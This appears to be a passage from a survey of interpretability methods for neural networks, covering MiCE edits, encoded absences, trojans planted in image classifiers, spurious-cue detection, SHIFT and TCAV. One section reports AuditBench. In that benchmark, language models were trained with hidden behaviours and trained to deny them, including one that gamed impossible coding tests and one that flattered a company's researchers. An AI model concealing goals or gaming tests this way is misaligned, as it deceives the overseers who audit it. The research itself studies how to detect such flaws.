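MiCE uses input attribution to decide where to edit, blanking out the tokens with the largest gradients. When Ross and colleagues trained the editor with random blanks instead, the average edit to a film review grew from 17% of the words to 26%. Attribution therefore helped locate the edit, although it couldn't supply the new words.

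MiCE's edits changed the prediction for all 5,000 film reviews in the test, for 99% of newsgroup posts and for at least 91% of reading-comprehension questions. In one film review, MiCE replaced the closing "7/10" with "4/10", and the prediction turned negative although the review was still full of praise. Across 902 small edits, the words that MiCE removed unusually often to turn a prediction negative included "10/10", "8/10" and "7/10". The model's predictions seemed to depend on the score, sometimes regardless of the rest of the review.

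The appendix to the preprint *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MiCE)* (2020) describes a test on a model with a deliberately introduced flaw. The researchers took a reading-comprehension dataset and put the phrase "It is interesting to note that" before the sentence containing the correct answer in 10% of the training examples, hoping the model would learn to choose whichever answer was closest to the phrase. Its test accuracy was 84%, the same as for a model trained on the original data, so accuracy didn't reveal the flaw. Highlighting parts of an ordinary story couldn't reveal it either, because the story didn't contain the phrase.

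MiCE inserted the phrase in 17.2% of its edits. One question was how many of a man's children went to a certain university, and in the story all of them did. MiCE added "It is interesting to note that three of them got good marks", and the model's answer changed from "all" to "three".

A developer who read ten such edits would probably see the phrase at least once. But the edit to the university story also added the word "three", so the phrase alone may not have changed the answer. The researchers don't report how often the phrase appears in edits for a model without the flaw. If they also trained the editor on the altered stories, it may have learned to insert the phrase whether or not the model relies on it. Once MiCE has been used to find the phrase, inserting only that phrase into many stories would be a better test of the model.

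Several different edits might also change the same prediction. When people edited 76 of the film reviews to reverse their meaning, MiCE changed only 30% of the words that they had changed, although both sets of edits changed the prediction. Some parts of a MiCE edit may be unnecessary. MiCE takes about 15 seconds per film review because the model and the editor have to run many times.

### Encoded absence

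CEM and MiCE look for a change in the final label. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues, in *What is Missing?*, ask what happens to a single neuron, which may be one of the model's outputs or a unit inside it. They say that a neuron encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to the input lowers the neuron's activation:

$$f_j([x,\,C=1])<f_j([x,\,C=0])$$

Here $f_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$, $x$ is the rest of the input, and $C$ is 1 if the concept is present and 0 if it isn't. The shop's model fits this definition, because its output is 3 points lower when a message contains "refund". The definition applies to one input at a time, so a neuron could encode an absence in one photograph but not in another.

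Here, a "concept" is any family of input patterns that have the same effect on the neuron, even if people have no name for it. In practice, Hesse and colleagues look for patterns that people can recognise, such as dogs' snouts.

They prove that networks can encode absences by showing how to build one. Take a neuron that should respond to an Irish setter. Give it a positive connection from a unit that detects setter features, and a negative connection from a unit that detects a spaniel's snout. If both connections have a strength of 1, the neuron computes

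$$z=\max(0,\;\text{setter}-\text{spaniel})$$

The maximum with zero is a ReLU, a common step in neural networks that turns negative numbers into zeros. With setter features and no spaniel snout, the neuron outputs 1. Adding the snout reduces this to 0, so the neuron encodes the snout's absence. Without the setter features, the output is 0 whether or not the snout is present, which is why the positive connection is necessary. A constant could also supply the positive input, as the 1 does in the shop's formula.

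### Looking where the concept is present

Integrated Gradients gives a spaniel's snout a score of zero when both the image and the baseline lack it. Hesse and colleagues suggest running the same method on other images. Non-target attribution measures how much each part of a spaniel image contributes to the score for "Irish setter". If the spaniel's snout lowers that score, it gets a negative attribution, and the researcher can infer that its absence helps the model recognise setters.

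In the shop's model, one would compute attributions for "satisfied" on a complaint such as "I want a refund", where the word "refund" gets a score of −3. Because the model is linear, the word has the same effect in every message, so the result also applies to the customer who wrote that her parcel had arrived.

Hesse and colleagues' second technique adapts feature visualization, which finds the input patterns that activate a neuron most strongly, either by generating them from noise or by picking them from a collection of images. Their version finds the patterns that activate the neuron least. They measure activation before the ReLU, because after it a strongly suppressed neuron and an inactive one would both output zero.

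The new part is using the results of these two calculations to find concepts whose absence matters. Both calculations already existed. A common adversarial attack also computes gradients for a class other than the correct one, and researchers minimised neurons' activations as early as 2017.

### Two networks with a known answer

For the first test, Hesse and colleagues set a network's weights by hand to imitate a model of motion detection in flies. The network takes two consecutive frames of a simple video, and its first layer has one channel for rightward motion and one for leftward motion. One output subtracts leftward motion from rightward motion, so it encodes the absence of leftward motion. The other output averages the two channels.

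On a video with only rightward motion, Integrated Gradients highlighted that motion for the subtracting output, which was correct but left out half of the rule. On a video with motion in both directions, it gave the leftward motion a negative score. The patch that activated the subtracting output least also showed leftward motion. For the averaging output, the lowest activation was zero, so the method did not falsely indicate an absence.

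The second test used a small network with learned weights. Its input images were 32 pixels square and mostly black, with 8 to 12 red, blue or purple pixels. Half of the images also had one green pixel, and the network's task was to detect it. Training sometimes failed, so the researchers used the best of five runs.

The weights for the "no green" output matched the construction above, with a positive connection from the red-and-blue channel and a negative one from the green channel. On an image without green, Integrated Gradients highlighted only the red and blue pixels. A reader could conclude from this that the network was detecting red and blue, although these colours were just as common in the other class. Non-target attribution gave the green pixel in another image a negative score for "no green".

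The method also gave the red and blue pixels negative scores for the "green" output, which nobody had planned. The trained weights showed that these pixels did lower that output, even though the number of them gave no information about the correct answer. One couldn't have guessed this from the task.

These tests are strong evidence because anyone can check the answer against the weights. But both networks have only two layers and very few concepts, so a negative score has few possible causes. Large networks give much messier results.

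### Whether an edit can separate presence from absence

Hesse and colleagues also tried a method from 2019 that explains a prediction by finding patches to swap between two images. It correctly picked out the green pixel, but the swap replaced that pixel, so it didn't show whether the network relied on green being present, on green being absent, or on both. They conclude that counterfactual explanations, which describe a change to the input that would change the output, generally can't explain neurons that encode absences.

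The argument works for swaps, which delete and insert at the same time, but it doesn't rule out counterfactuals in general. *Efficient computation of contrastive explanations* (2020) argues that finding a pertinent negative, which only adds to the input, is equivalent to finding a counterfactual. A MiCE edit often deletes and inserts together, but a developer can make the two changes separately and run the model on each. Hesse and colleagues also criticise CEM for treating black pixels as absence, which is fair for the 2018 version but doesn't address the attribute-based version from 2019.

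A better objection to pertinent negatives is that a label can change without its own score falling, because a rival's score can rise above it. Adding a line to the 3 might lower the score for "3", or it might raise the score for "5" and leave the score for "3" unchanged. The output for "3" encodes the line's absence only in the first case. CEM's objective contains only the difference between the two scores, so it does not distinguish these cases. Recording both scores before and after adding the line would show which had happened.

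### Patches in photographs

For larger networks, Hesse and colleagues used three models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They took each channel in a late layer and found the 100 photographs that activated it most. They then pasted a patch 48 pixels square into a random corner of each photograph and measured the activation again. These are the averages over all channels:

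| Model | No patch | Random patch | Least activating patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG19 | 2.98 | 2.68 | 0.94 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 | −0.14 | −0.18 | −0.24 | −0.17 |

The random patches control for the effect of pasting in any patch. In VGG19, they lowered the average by 0.30, while the least activating patches lowered it by 2.04. The effect was smaller in ViT-B/16, a vision transformer, where it was measured differently, based on the lowest activation within each image.

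They also tested an earlier method that describes neurons with logical rules such as "A and not B". In that method, "not B" means that the neuron is active in places where B doesn't appear, which doesn't imply that B suppresses it. When they tested for suppression in VGG19, the activation was almost the same with B added (2.51) as with a random patch added (2.53).

The least activating patches were the most extreme of a very large number of candidates, so some gap between them and the random patches was expected. Their effect in other photographs is more informative, because they still suppressed the channel where it had been highly active. Almost every channel had such patches: all 512 in VGG19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50, and 615 of 768 neurons in ViT-B/16. When encoded absences are this common, a researcher learns little about a model from finding one without also knowing which concept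 is absent and whether the absence affects predictions.

In a further experiment, the researchers took each photograph that ResNet-50 had classified correctly, found the most important channel, and pasted that channel's eight least activating patches around the border. This changed the prediction 84% of the time, compared with 8% for random patches. But a patch from a photograph of another dog can also add evidence for that dog. When the researchers prevented any neuron's activation from rising, the figures fell to 8.2% and 3.5%. So suppression alone changes some predictions, but most of the original 84% seems to depend on evidence for other classes. The researchers call their estimate conservative because they chose the patches using only one channel.

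Hesse and colleagues illustrate the concepts involved with three channels in ResNet-50. One responds to features of border collies and is suppressed by features of Leonbergers, another dog breed. They suggest that the network distinguishes similar classes partly by the absence of the other class's features. For each channel, they hand-picked three of the eight least activating patches, and the full sets for two of the channels contain several different concepts. The pattern is plausible, but these examples don't show how common it is.

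### A shortcut in skin-lesion images

A collection of skin-lesion photographs has coloured patches next to some of the benign lesions, and models trained on it may learn to use them. Hesse and colleagues made an extreme version by adding a coloured patch to every benign training image and to no malignant ones. A model trained on this version can treat a patch as evidence that a lesion is benign, or the lack of one as evidence that it is malignant.

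An existing remedy computes attributions during training and penalises the model if the patch contributes to the correct label. Here that means penalising the patch's contribution to the "benign" output. Hesse and colleagues added a penalty for its contribution to the "malignant" output on the same images, using non-target attribution. They averaged the accuracy over five training runs:

| Training method | Patches on benign images | Patches on malignant images | No patches |
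|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 0.99 | 0.02 | 0.51 |
| Penalty for presence | 0.92 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
| Penalty for presence and absence | 0.89 | 0.59 | 0.81 |

Without a penalty, the model relied almost entirely on detecting the patch. The usual penalty helped, but the second raised accuracy further in both tests that broke the link between patches and benign lesions. This is good evidence that the negative scores were faithful, because acting on them changed the model's behaviour in the expected direction. The scores are also useful in practice, provided that someone already knows about the shortcut and can mark where the patches are.

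The researchers conclude that their method removes the bias, since a model trained without patches also reached 0.81 on images without them. That conclusion seems too strong, because with both penalties the model recognised 88% of malignant lesions without a patch but only 43% of those with one. Adding a patch to an image of a malignant lesion would still make the model miss it more than half the time.

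The second penalty also helped when only half of the training images had the bias, raising accuracy with patches on malignant images from 0.46 to 0.64. In a vision transformer, it raised this accuracy from 0.56 to 0.60, so most of the improvement there came from the usual penalty.

### Cost, noise and the choice of comparison images

In the skin-lesion experiment, non-target attribution roughly doubled the computation because there were two classes. ImageNet has 1,000, and computing attributions for every class on every photograph would be impractical. Hesse and colleagues suggest first finding the patches that activate a channel least, then running attribution only on the photographs containing them. With ten photographs chosen this way per channel in ResNet-50, the average negative attribution was 178, compared with 112 for ten random photographs.

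The figure of 112 shows how noisy the scores are. Random photographs may contain some suppressing features, but Integrated Gradients also produces negative scores for other reasons. In a check on the skin-lesion model, malignant images had a total negative attribution of 927 without an added patch and 1,469 with one. In the same check on the green-pixel network, the total went from 0 to about 10. Hesse and colleagues accept that a negative score doesn't prove an encoded absence, and they recommend confirming it by inserting the concept where possible.

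The results also depend on the comparison images. If none of the shop's other messages contains "refund", non-target attribution can't find it either. The method lets an explanation draw on the parts of a whole collection instead of one input, but someone still has to work out what the highlighted region shows.

Even a collection that contains the concept may not reveal its effect. Suppose the comparison image has a spaniel's snout but no setter features. The setter neuron described earlier outputs 0 with or without the snout, so the snout gets no negative score. Measuring the neuron before its ReLU fixes this for that neuron, but a ReLU in any earlier layer can hide the effect in the same way. The best comparison images therefore closely resemble the original and contain the missing concept, but they are hard to obtain without already knowing the concept.

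All of these experiments used image classifiers. Hesse and colleagues suggest that non-target attribution could also show which concepts in a text make a language model less likely to produce a particular next word, but they haven't tested this.

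## Planted flaws: heatmaps against tools that generate new features

The two-layer networks in the previous section were small enough to check by reading their weights. Nobody can do that with a network that has millions of weights, but researchers can train a flaw into one and test whether an explanation reveals it. Because they know what the flaw is, they can score the explanation themselves, or give it to people who don't know about the flaw and count how many find it. If few people do, the explanation may not show the flaw, or the readers may have overlooked it.

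### Twelve trojans in one classifier

A trojan is a planted link between a trigger and a wrong answer. Casper, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools*, planted twelve in a ResNet-50 by altering or relabelling a small share of its ImageNet training photographs. There were four of each type:

| Trigger | Example | How often the trigger worked |
|---|---|---|
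| A patch pasted into the photograph | A smiley emoji on anything gives "bullfrog" | 92–98% |
| A style applied to the whole photograph | A jellybean texture on a piggy bank gives "ruler" | 82–100% |
| An object that was already in the scene | A fork gives "cicada" | 31–43% |

Each patch or style appeared in one in 3,000 training photographs, and each object trigger in about one in 1,500. The network's accuracy on ordinary photographs fell by only 2.9 percentage points. Half of the patches and styles worked on just one kind of object. For example, a strawberry made the network label a red wolf a "goose" but didn't have this effect on other animals.

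### Heatmaps on photographs that contain the trigger

A heatmap colours an image by its attribution scores, so it can only mark a smiley emoji if the photograph has one. Casper and colleagues therefore ran 16 attribution methods, including Integrated Gradients, LIME and several versions of SHAP, on 100 photographs that already had the patches in them. They measured how well each heatmap correlated with the true outline of the patch. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which marks the outlines of objects without using the network.

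Occlusion, which covers one region at a time and records the change in output, was the only method that consistently beat the edge detector. Five other methods, including LIME and one version of SHAP but not Integrated Gradients, did modestly better than the edge detector on average.

The correlation is a strict measure, because a person could notice a patch even if the heatmap highlighted only part of it. If a strawberry only works on a red wolf, a faithful heatmap should also attribute some of the effect to the wolf, which would lower the correlation. The test involved no people, so it doesn't show whether a developer would have spotted the patches.

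Casper and colleagues also make a more basic objection, that attribution doesn't help a developer who has no image that triggers the flaw. A developer who has one, such as a photograph of a wallet with a green star that the model labels "orangutan", already knows that something is wrong and can test the star by removing it. They do accept that attribution, by showing where to edit, has helped researchers find text that fools language models. MiCE also uses attribution to choose where to edit.

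People easily overlook things in data they already have, which weakens the objection. In the wolf experiment by Ribeiro and colleagues, many students mentioned the snow only after seeing the highlights.

### Generating the trigger from scratch

Feature synthesis starts from the network and a label, and generates an input that strongly drives the network towards that label. One of the simpler versions makes an "adversarial patch". It begins with a random patch $p$ and adjusts the pixels to make the label $c$ more likely wherever the patch appears. In outline, it looks for

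$$\max_p\;\mathbb{E}_{x,t}\bigl[\log P\bigl(c\mid x\text{ with }t(p)\text{ pasted in}\bigr)\bigr]-\lambda R(p)$$

Here $x$ is a photograph, $t$ is a random change to the patch's position and appearance, $R$ penalises abrupt differences between neighbouring pixels, and $\lambda$ sets the size of the penalty. If the network has learned that a smiley means "bullfrog", the search may produce a patch that looks like a smiley, although none of the photographs contains one.

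Casper and colleagues tested seven existing tools: the adversarial patch, TABOR (which reconstructs trojans), four versions of feature visualization, and "robust feature-level adversaries", which adjusts the activations inside an image generator instead of the pixels directly. They also built two variants of this last tool. One retrains the generator so that it can produce many different patches. The other, SNAFUE, searches a collection of real images for those that produce activations similar to those from the synthetic patches.

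For each trojan, people saw the ten best images from a tool and chose the trigger from eight options, so guessing would be right 12.5% of the time. The survey had 1,000 participants: 100 for each of the nine tools, and 100 who saw the images from all of them.

No tool led people to the right answer more than half the time on average. The best were SNAFUE, the two versions of robust feature-level adversaries, and one version of feature visualization. People did slightly better when they saw the images from all nine tools together than with the best single tool, but the difference was not statistically significant. Images of what activates neurons inside the network helped less than images for the output label, probably because many of those neurons also respond to things unrelated to the trojan. People answered the questions better than CLIP, a model that matches images with text.

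Every tool failed on the style triggers. One of these, a jellybean texture, covers the whole photograph, like the sepia tint that LIME could not explain. Most of the tools generate patches, which show such a texture poorly, but TABOR also failed, even though the researchers had adapted it to change the whole image.

The scores for heatmaps and feature synthesis are not comparable. Heatmaps had to mark a trigger that was already in the photograph and were scored by a formula, while synthesis tools had to produce the trigger themselves and were scored by people's answers. Casper and colleagues say that synthesis tools "do more with less", which is fair in that the tools didn't need photographs containing the trigger. But the researchers gave each tool the label that the trojan produced, and a developer who didn't know it would have to search all 1,000 labels.

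### Guessing without a list of options

Choosing "fork" from eight options is also easier than thinking of it unprompted. *The SaTML 2024 CNN Interpretability Competition* (Casper, Yun and colleagues, 2024) describes a contest that included a harder version, in which contestants had to name the triggers of four secret trojans in the same network, using any method they liked. Two of the five entries named all four: a spoon, a carrot, a chair and a potted plant. SNAFUE found only the spoon. In the contest's multiple-choice round, one entry beat the previous record of 49%, but style triggers remained very hard to identify.

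One of the two entries that named every secret trigger was *TextCAVs* (2024), which ranks words by how strongly the network's output for a label responds to the concept they name. Users can test any word, but most top-ranked words would be ordinary associations, such as "drumsticks" for "drum". To remove these automatically, TextCAVs compares the network with one that has no trojans and keeps the words that affect only the trojaned one. The other successful entry also used a clean network, but one may not exist when the flaw is natural.

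### When the user does not know what to look for

*Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2022) describes a hypothetical engineer who receives a model for detecting arthritis in knee X-rays. She doesn't know that the model relies on a hospital's tag in the image.

The experiments used models trained on hand X-rays, knee X-rays and photographs of dogs. In the flawed models' training data, one class always came with a cue (a text tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background). A model counted as flawed only if adding the cue to images of other classes changed the prediction to the cue's class more than 85% of the time, and as normal only if this happened less than 10% of the time.

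The researchers compared heatmaps using a similarity score on which 1 means identical. They treat 0.2 to 0.4 as weak similarity and 0.5 to 0.7 as moderate. These are the results for Integrated Gradients with the tag:

| Heatmaps compared | Hands | Knees | Dogs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed model on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.67 | 0.47 | 0.79 |
| Normal model on tagged images, and a map that marks only the tag | 0.46 | 0.41 | 0.77 |
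| Flawed and normal models on images without a tag | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.39 |

When the tag was present, the flawed model's heatmaps tended to mark it, but so did the normal model's, even though that model ignored the tag. On the dogs, the two scores are almost the same, so a heatmap that marked the tag would tell an engineer very little about whether the model used it. With the blurred background, the scores in the first row fell to between 0.17 and 0.31, so the heatmaps mostly missed the blur even when it was present.

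The last row represents an engineer who has no tagged images. Adebayo and colleagues conclude that her heatmaps would not reveal the problem. But by their own scale, the two models' heatmaps are only weakly similar. This difference wouldn't help her much, because she has only one model and nothing in its heatmaps would point to a tag. Comparing two normal models would show how much of the difference is unrelated to the flaw.

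The researchers also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept that the user defines with example images. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers supplied them as concepts, but it detected the blur poorly. When they supplied only the bones that a radiologist would check, the scores for flawed and normal models did not differ significantly. TCAV gave fewer false alarms than the heatmaps, but its user has to think of the tag first. A related method finds its own concepts by cutting images into segments. It isolated the tag in only 25% of the images they tried and was ineffective for the stripes and the blur.

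The third approach, influence functions, ranks training images by how much each one affects the model's error on a given test image. If the engineer picks a tagged X-ray, the top images are mostly other tagged X-rays, but she needs a reason to pick a tagged one in the first place. The ranking can also be falsely reassuring, because in the flawed models more of the top images came from the same class as the test image, which some researchers treat as a sign of a good explanation.

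Finally, 200 people rated whether they would recommend a dog-breed classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). The researchers warned one group about possible spurious cues. These are the median ratings:

| Explanation | Normal model, no warning | Flawed model, no warning | Normal model, warning | Flawed model, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| Heatmap | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
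| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both TCAV and a warning rejected the flawed model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore doubt that any of the three approaches helps people who don't already suspect the cue. Their table is slightly more encouraging, because without a warning, people who saw heatmaps or TCAV scores gave the flawed model a 3 and the normal one a 4, while people with no explanation gave both a 4. But a 3 is only a neutral rating and would not stop a hospital from using the model. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS): Some Post-Hoc Explanations May be Effective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlations* (2022) also disputes the general conclusion and proposes a way to score every type of explanation on the same scale.

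### Switching off an unwanted cue

Someone who finds a cue may want to stop the model from using it. *Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) tested this on a classifier that labels the subjects of short biographies as professors or nurses. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse was a woman, so gender predicted the label perfectly.

The classifier used the hidden activations of a small language model, Pythia-70M. The researchers broke these down with sparse autoencoders, which are networks that rewrite an activation $\mathbf{x}$ as a sum of a few features from a large dictionary:

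$$\mathbf{x}=\sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{v}_i+\mathbf{b}+\boldsymbol{\epsilon}(\mathbf{x})$$

Each $\mathbf{v}_i$ is a direction in the activations, $f_i$ is how strongly feature $i$ is active, $\mathbf{b}$ is a constant, and $\boldsymbol{\epsilon}$ is the part the dictionary does not capture. People work out what a feature represents by reading the texts that activate it most.

To find the features that mattered, the researchers estimated how the classifier's error would change if each $f_i$ were set to zero. They used a version of Integrated Gradients with zero as the baseline. This is close to the calculation behind a highlight, but it scores features in the hidden activations instead of tokens.

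This produced 67 features. The researchers read examples for each, judged 55 irrelevant to the person's profession, and switched those off. They call this technique SHIFT. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. In the table, "worst group" is the lowest accuracy among these four groups. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal.

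| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Classifier restricted to a list of concepts | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then more training on the same data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen using balanced data | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 features chosen using balanced data | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
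| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

SHIFT removed nearly all of the dependence on gender without using any balanced data. It also did better on the worst-performing group than a method that automatically chose 55 features using balanced data. The researchers tried the same procedure with individual neurons but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

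Switching the features off changed the classifier's behaviour as predicted, which is strong evidence that they affected its output. The result is weaker evidence that people can find an unknown flaw this way, because the researchers who judged the features had planted the cue themselves.

The cue may also have been too easy. *SHIFT relies on token-level features to de-bias Bias in Bios*, a post on the Alignment Forum, describes a simpler fix, deleting gender-related words from the biographies. On a different language model, a classifier trained on the biased data without those words reached 92.7% on balanced data, compared with 89% for one trained on balanced data. So most of the cue seems to be in words such as "she", which a heatmap can highlight. Someone has to suspect gender before they can choose which words to delete. A list of features might lead them to suspect it, but so might a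 highlight on "she".

### Hidden behaviours in language models

*AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) is a larger benchmark that tests tools on language models. The researchers planted 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B, such as a subtle preference for Russia's geopolitical interests. They trained each behaviour in four ways, which gave 56 models, and also trained the models not to confess when asked. An investigator, itself a language model, then questioned each model and made up to ten guesses about its hidden behaviour. Because the investigator was automated, the researchers could repeat the test 16 times for every combination of model and tool.

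With ordinary chat alone, the investigator succeeded 35.5% of the time. The best three tools raised this to between 51.6% and 58.0%. All three use a second language model to write many varied prompts and return the target model's responses to the investigator. In one case the target continues raw text, and in another it writes the user's next message. One model gave only positive feedback to researchers from the AI company Anthropic. When it had to write users' messages, it invented users who said they worked there, and the investigator followed up on that clue.

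As in the image benchmark, the most successful tools generated new inputs. Tools that examine the model's hidden activations did worse. Sparse autoencoders gave little benefit overall but helped in some cases. On one model with a hidden bias against AI regulation, they raised the number of successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16, but three other tools reached 14 or 15. The sparse autoencoder tool may have done worse because it examined activations on 50 generic prompts. If none of those prompts triggers the behaviour, the activations may contain little sign of it.

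Sometimes a tool found relevant evidence but the investigator didn't use it. One model cheated on impossible programming problems by writing code that passed only the given tests. The sparse autoencoder found features related to the input and output formats of competitive programming, but the investigator kept asking generic questions about coding and puzzles. Sheshadri and colleagues call this the "tool-to-agent gap". Their benchmark did not include input attribution, so it doesn't show how heatmaps compare with the other tools.

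### How planted flaws differ from natural ones

Planted flaws may be unusually easy to find. Casper and colleagues point out that trojans tend to link trigger and response very strongly. Sheshadri and colleagues raise a similar concern about their own models, because training on a narrow task changes a small, recognisable part of a model's activations. A flaw that develops gradually during ordinary training may be more spread out.

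The way researchers plant a flaw also affects which tools work. When Sheshadri and colleagues trained models on documents describing a behaviour, the best tool succeeded in more than 80% of runs. When they trained models on example conversations instead and used the stronger of their two methods for preventing confessions, no tool beat ordinary chat by more than 2.1 percentage points. Nobody knows which training setup produces flaws closer to natural ones.

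Researchers also tend to plant flaws they can describe, such as a fork or a hospital tag. A network may have learned a cue that no short phrase describes, and a multiple-choice survey can't test for such a cue.

Casper and colleagues looked for natural flaws by running SNAFUE on an ordinary classifier with no trojans. They found that pasting a picture of a cat onto an envelope could make the network call the envelope a carton. SNAFUE also found successful patches for all nine pairs of classes where earlier researchers, with some human guidance, had discovered such errors. It was much less successful when the classes had little in common. In a test of whether patches could make the network mistake clothing for traffic-related objects, only one of 1,000 real images worked on at least half of the photographs.

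Repeating such a test only confirms that the patch works. As with a highlight, a person still has to work out whether the network is responding to, for example, cats or white fur.

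## Concepts in a classifier's hidden layers, tested by removing them

To find out whether a network responds to cats or to white fur, a researcher can collect pictures of each and compare how the network represents them. Each property may have a direction in the hidden activations, even though neither is a single pixel or patch.

### TCAV

Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced TCAV (Testing with Concept Activation Vectors), the method that Adebayo and colleagues later tried on planted cues. To find out whether stripes matter to a network's "zebra" output, a user takes these steps:

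1. Collect pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one test, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to tell the two sets of activations apart. The vector at right angles to its boundary, pointing towards the striped side, is the concept activation vector $v$.
4. For each zebra photograph, calculate how fast the "zebra" output would change if the activations moved slightly in the direction of $v$.
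5. Count the share of zebra photographs for which this change is positive. That share is the TCAV score.

In symbols, let $f(x)$ be the activations for photograph $x$, $h$ the rest of the network up to the "zebra" output, and $X$ the set of zebra photographs. Then

$$S(x)=\nabla h\bigl(f(x)\bigr)\cdot v,\qquad \text{TCAV}=\frac{|\{x\in X:S(x)>0\}|}{|X|}$$

Even a meaningless set of pictures produces a vector, which may score highly. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures. They keep a concept only if a t-test shows that its average score differs from 0.5. At one layer, "dotted" scored highly for zebras but failed the test.

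On two standard image classifiers, TCAV linked red to fire engines and stripes to zebras, as expected. It also linked the concept "female" to aprons, although neither network had gender among its labels.

In Bastings and Filippova's terms, the directional derivative measures sensitivity, not saliency, so it can be nonzero for a concept that the input lacks. If we treat the two word slots in the shop's model as a layer and $v$ points along the slot for "refund", the derivative is −3 for every message, including the one about the parcel, so the TCAV score for "satisfied" is 0. This score is as far from 0.5 as a score of 1, and it correctly indicates that refunds count against satisfaction. But someone still has to suggest refunds as a concept to test.

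The vector may also represent something other than the concept it is named after. Kim and colleagues made a vector from pictures of CEOs and used it to rank pictures of stripes. The three closest matches were pinstripes, probably because CEOs wear suits. A high score for "CEO" could therefore mean that a network responds to suits.

### Captions as a test

To check TCAV against a known answer, Kim and colleagues trained four networks on pictures of zebras, cabs and cucumbers with captions written into them. The captions were always right for one network and less reliable for the others. They estimated how much each network relied on the picture by measuring its accuracy on pictures without captions. For cabs, every network relied mainly on the picture, and TCAV gave the same result. For cucumbers, reliance on the picture grew as the captions became less reliable, and so did the picture's TCAV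 score.

The researchers also showed 50 people heatmaps from two of these networks, made with Integrated Gradients and one other method, and asked how important the picture and the caption were. People identified the more important one 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and they were about as confident when wrong as when right.

This is good evidence that people misread those heatmaps, but the comparison with TCAV is uneven, because the researchers themselves compared TCAV's scores with the answer rather than asking the participants to interpret them. Also, the failure was not caused by an inability to show captions in a heatmap, since a caption occupies a definite region of the picture that a heatmap could have marked.

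Kim and colleagues also applied TCAV to a model that grades diabetic eye disease from photographs of the retina. For mild cases, TCAV gave a fairly high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with a more severe grade, and the model often graded mild cases too high. A doctor said she would like to tell the model to give the aneurysms less weight, but the researchers didn't test whether that would correct the errors.

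### Concepts that only matter together

TCAV measures the effect of a small step in one direction, which can hide a concept whose effect depends on another. Suppose a model outputs 1 when exactly one of two concepts is present:

$$f=a+b-2ab$$

The derivative with respect to $a$ is $1-2b$. The output is 1 for inputs with only $a$, where the derivative is +1, and for inputs with only $b$, where it is −1. If both kinds of input are equally common, the TCAV score for $a$ is 0.5, which the significance test treats as no relationship. The same is true of $b$, even though the output depends only on $a$ and $b$.

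Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, use a similar example to argue for scoring concepts as a set. They first measure how well the set accounts for the model's predictions, then divide the credit among its members with a Shapley formula, a step they call ConceptSHAP.

For the first step, they split the network at a hidden layer. They replace the activations there with a short list of numbers that records how closely each part of the input matches each concept. A small extra network learns to turn this list back into activations, and the rest of the original network makes its prediction from those. If $A(C)$ is the best accuracy achievable this way with the concepts in set $C$, $A_f$ is the original network's accuracy, and $a_r$ is the accuracy of guessing, the completeness of the set is

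$$\eta(C)=\frac{A(C)-a_r}{A_f-a_r}$$

(This is not the completeness of Integrated Gradients.)

The second step uses SHAP's formula with concepts as the players and completeness as the payout. In the example above, knowing only $a$ or only $b$ gives no better accuracy than guessing, so each has a completeness of 0. Together they have a completeness of 1, and ConceptSHAP gives each 0.5.

Yeh and colleagues also search for the concepts automatically, instead of asking a user for examples. They look for directions that give high completeness, lie close to a consistent group of training snippets, and differ from each other. They tested this on artificial images in which 5 of 15 shapes determined the labels. People who saw the snippets closest to each direction identified all 5 shapes, compared with averages of 2.75 to 3.9 for four other methods.

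On film reviews, they found four concepts with a joint completeness of 0.97. To test these, they took ten-word snippets close to each concept and added five of them to the end of every test review. Before this, the average output was 0.516, where 1 is positive.

| Typical words in the snippets | ConceptSHAP score | Average output with snippets added |
|---|---|---|
| worst, awful, waste | 0.280 | 0.103 |
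| not, too, never | 0.306 | 0.364 |
| like, love, good | 0.174 | 0.594 |
| excellent, perfect, hilarious | 0.141 | 0.678 |

The output moved in the expected direction each time, but "awful" would probably lower it whether or not the network had a matching concept. Removing the concept from the activations would have been a more direct test. The four scores should also add up to 0.97, but the printed ones add up to 0.901.

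High completeness is less impressive when there are only two labels, because a single direction that meant "positive review" could have a completeness near 1 and explain almost nothing about why a review counted as positive. Someone also has to name each concept from its snippets, and one of the snippets closest to the third, supposedly positive concept includes the words "tv movies i hate".

SHAP assigns credit for the output on one input, while ConceptSHAP assigns credit for accuracy over a whole dataset. A ConceptSHAP score therefore can't explain why the network misread one review. *Instance-wise or Class-wise?* (2021) makes this objection to both TCAV and ConceptSHAP, which explain whole classes and reveal little about the structure of any single input.

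### LACOAT and the several senses of "trump"

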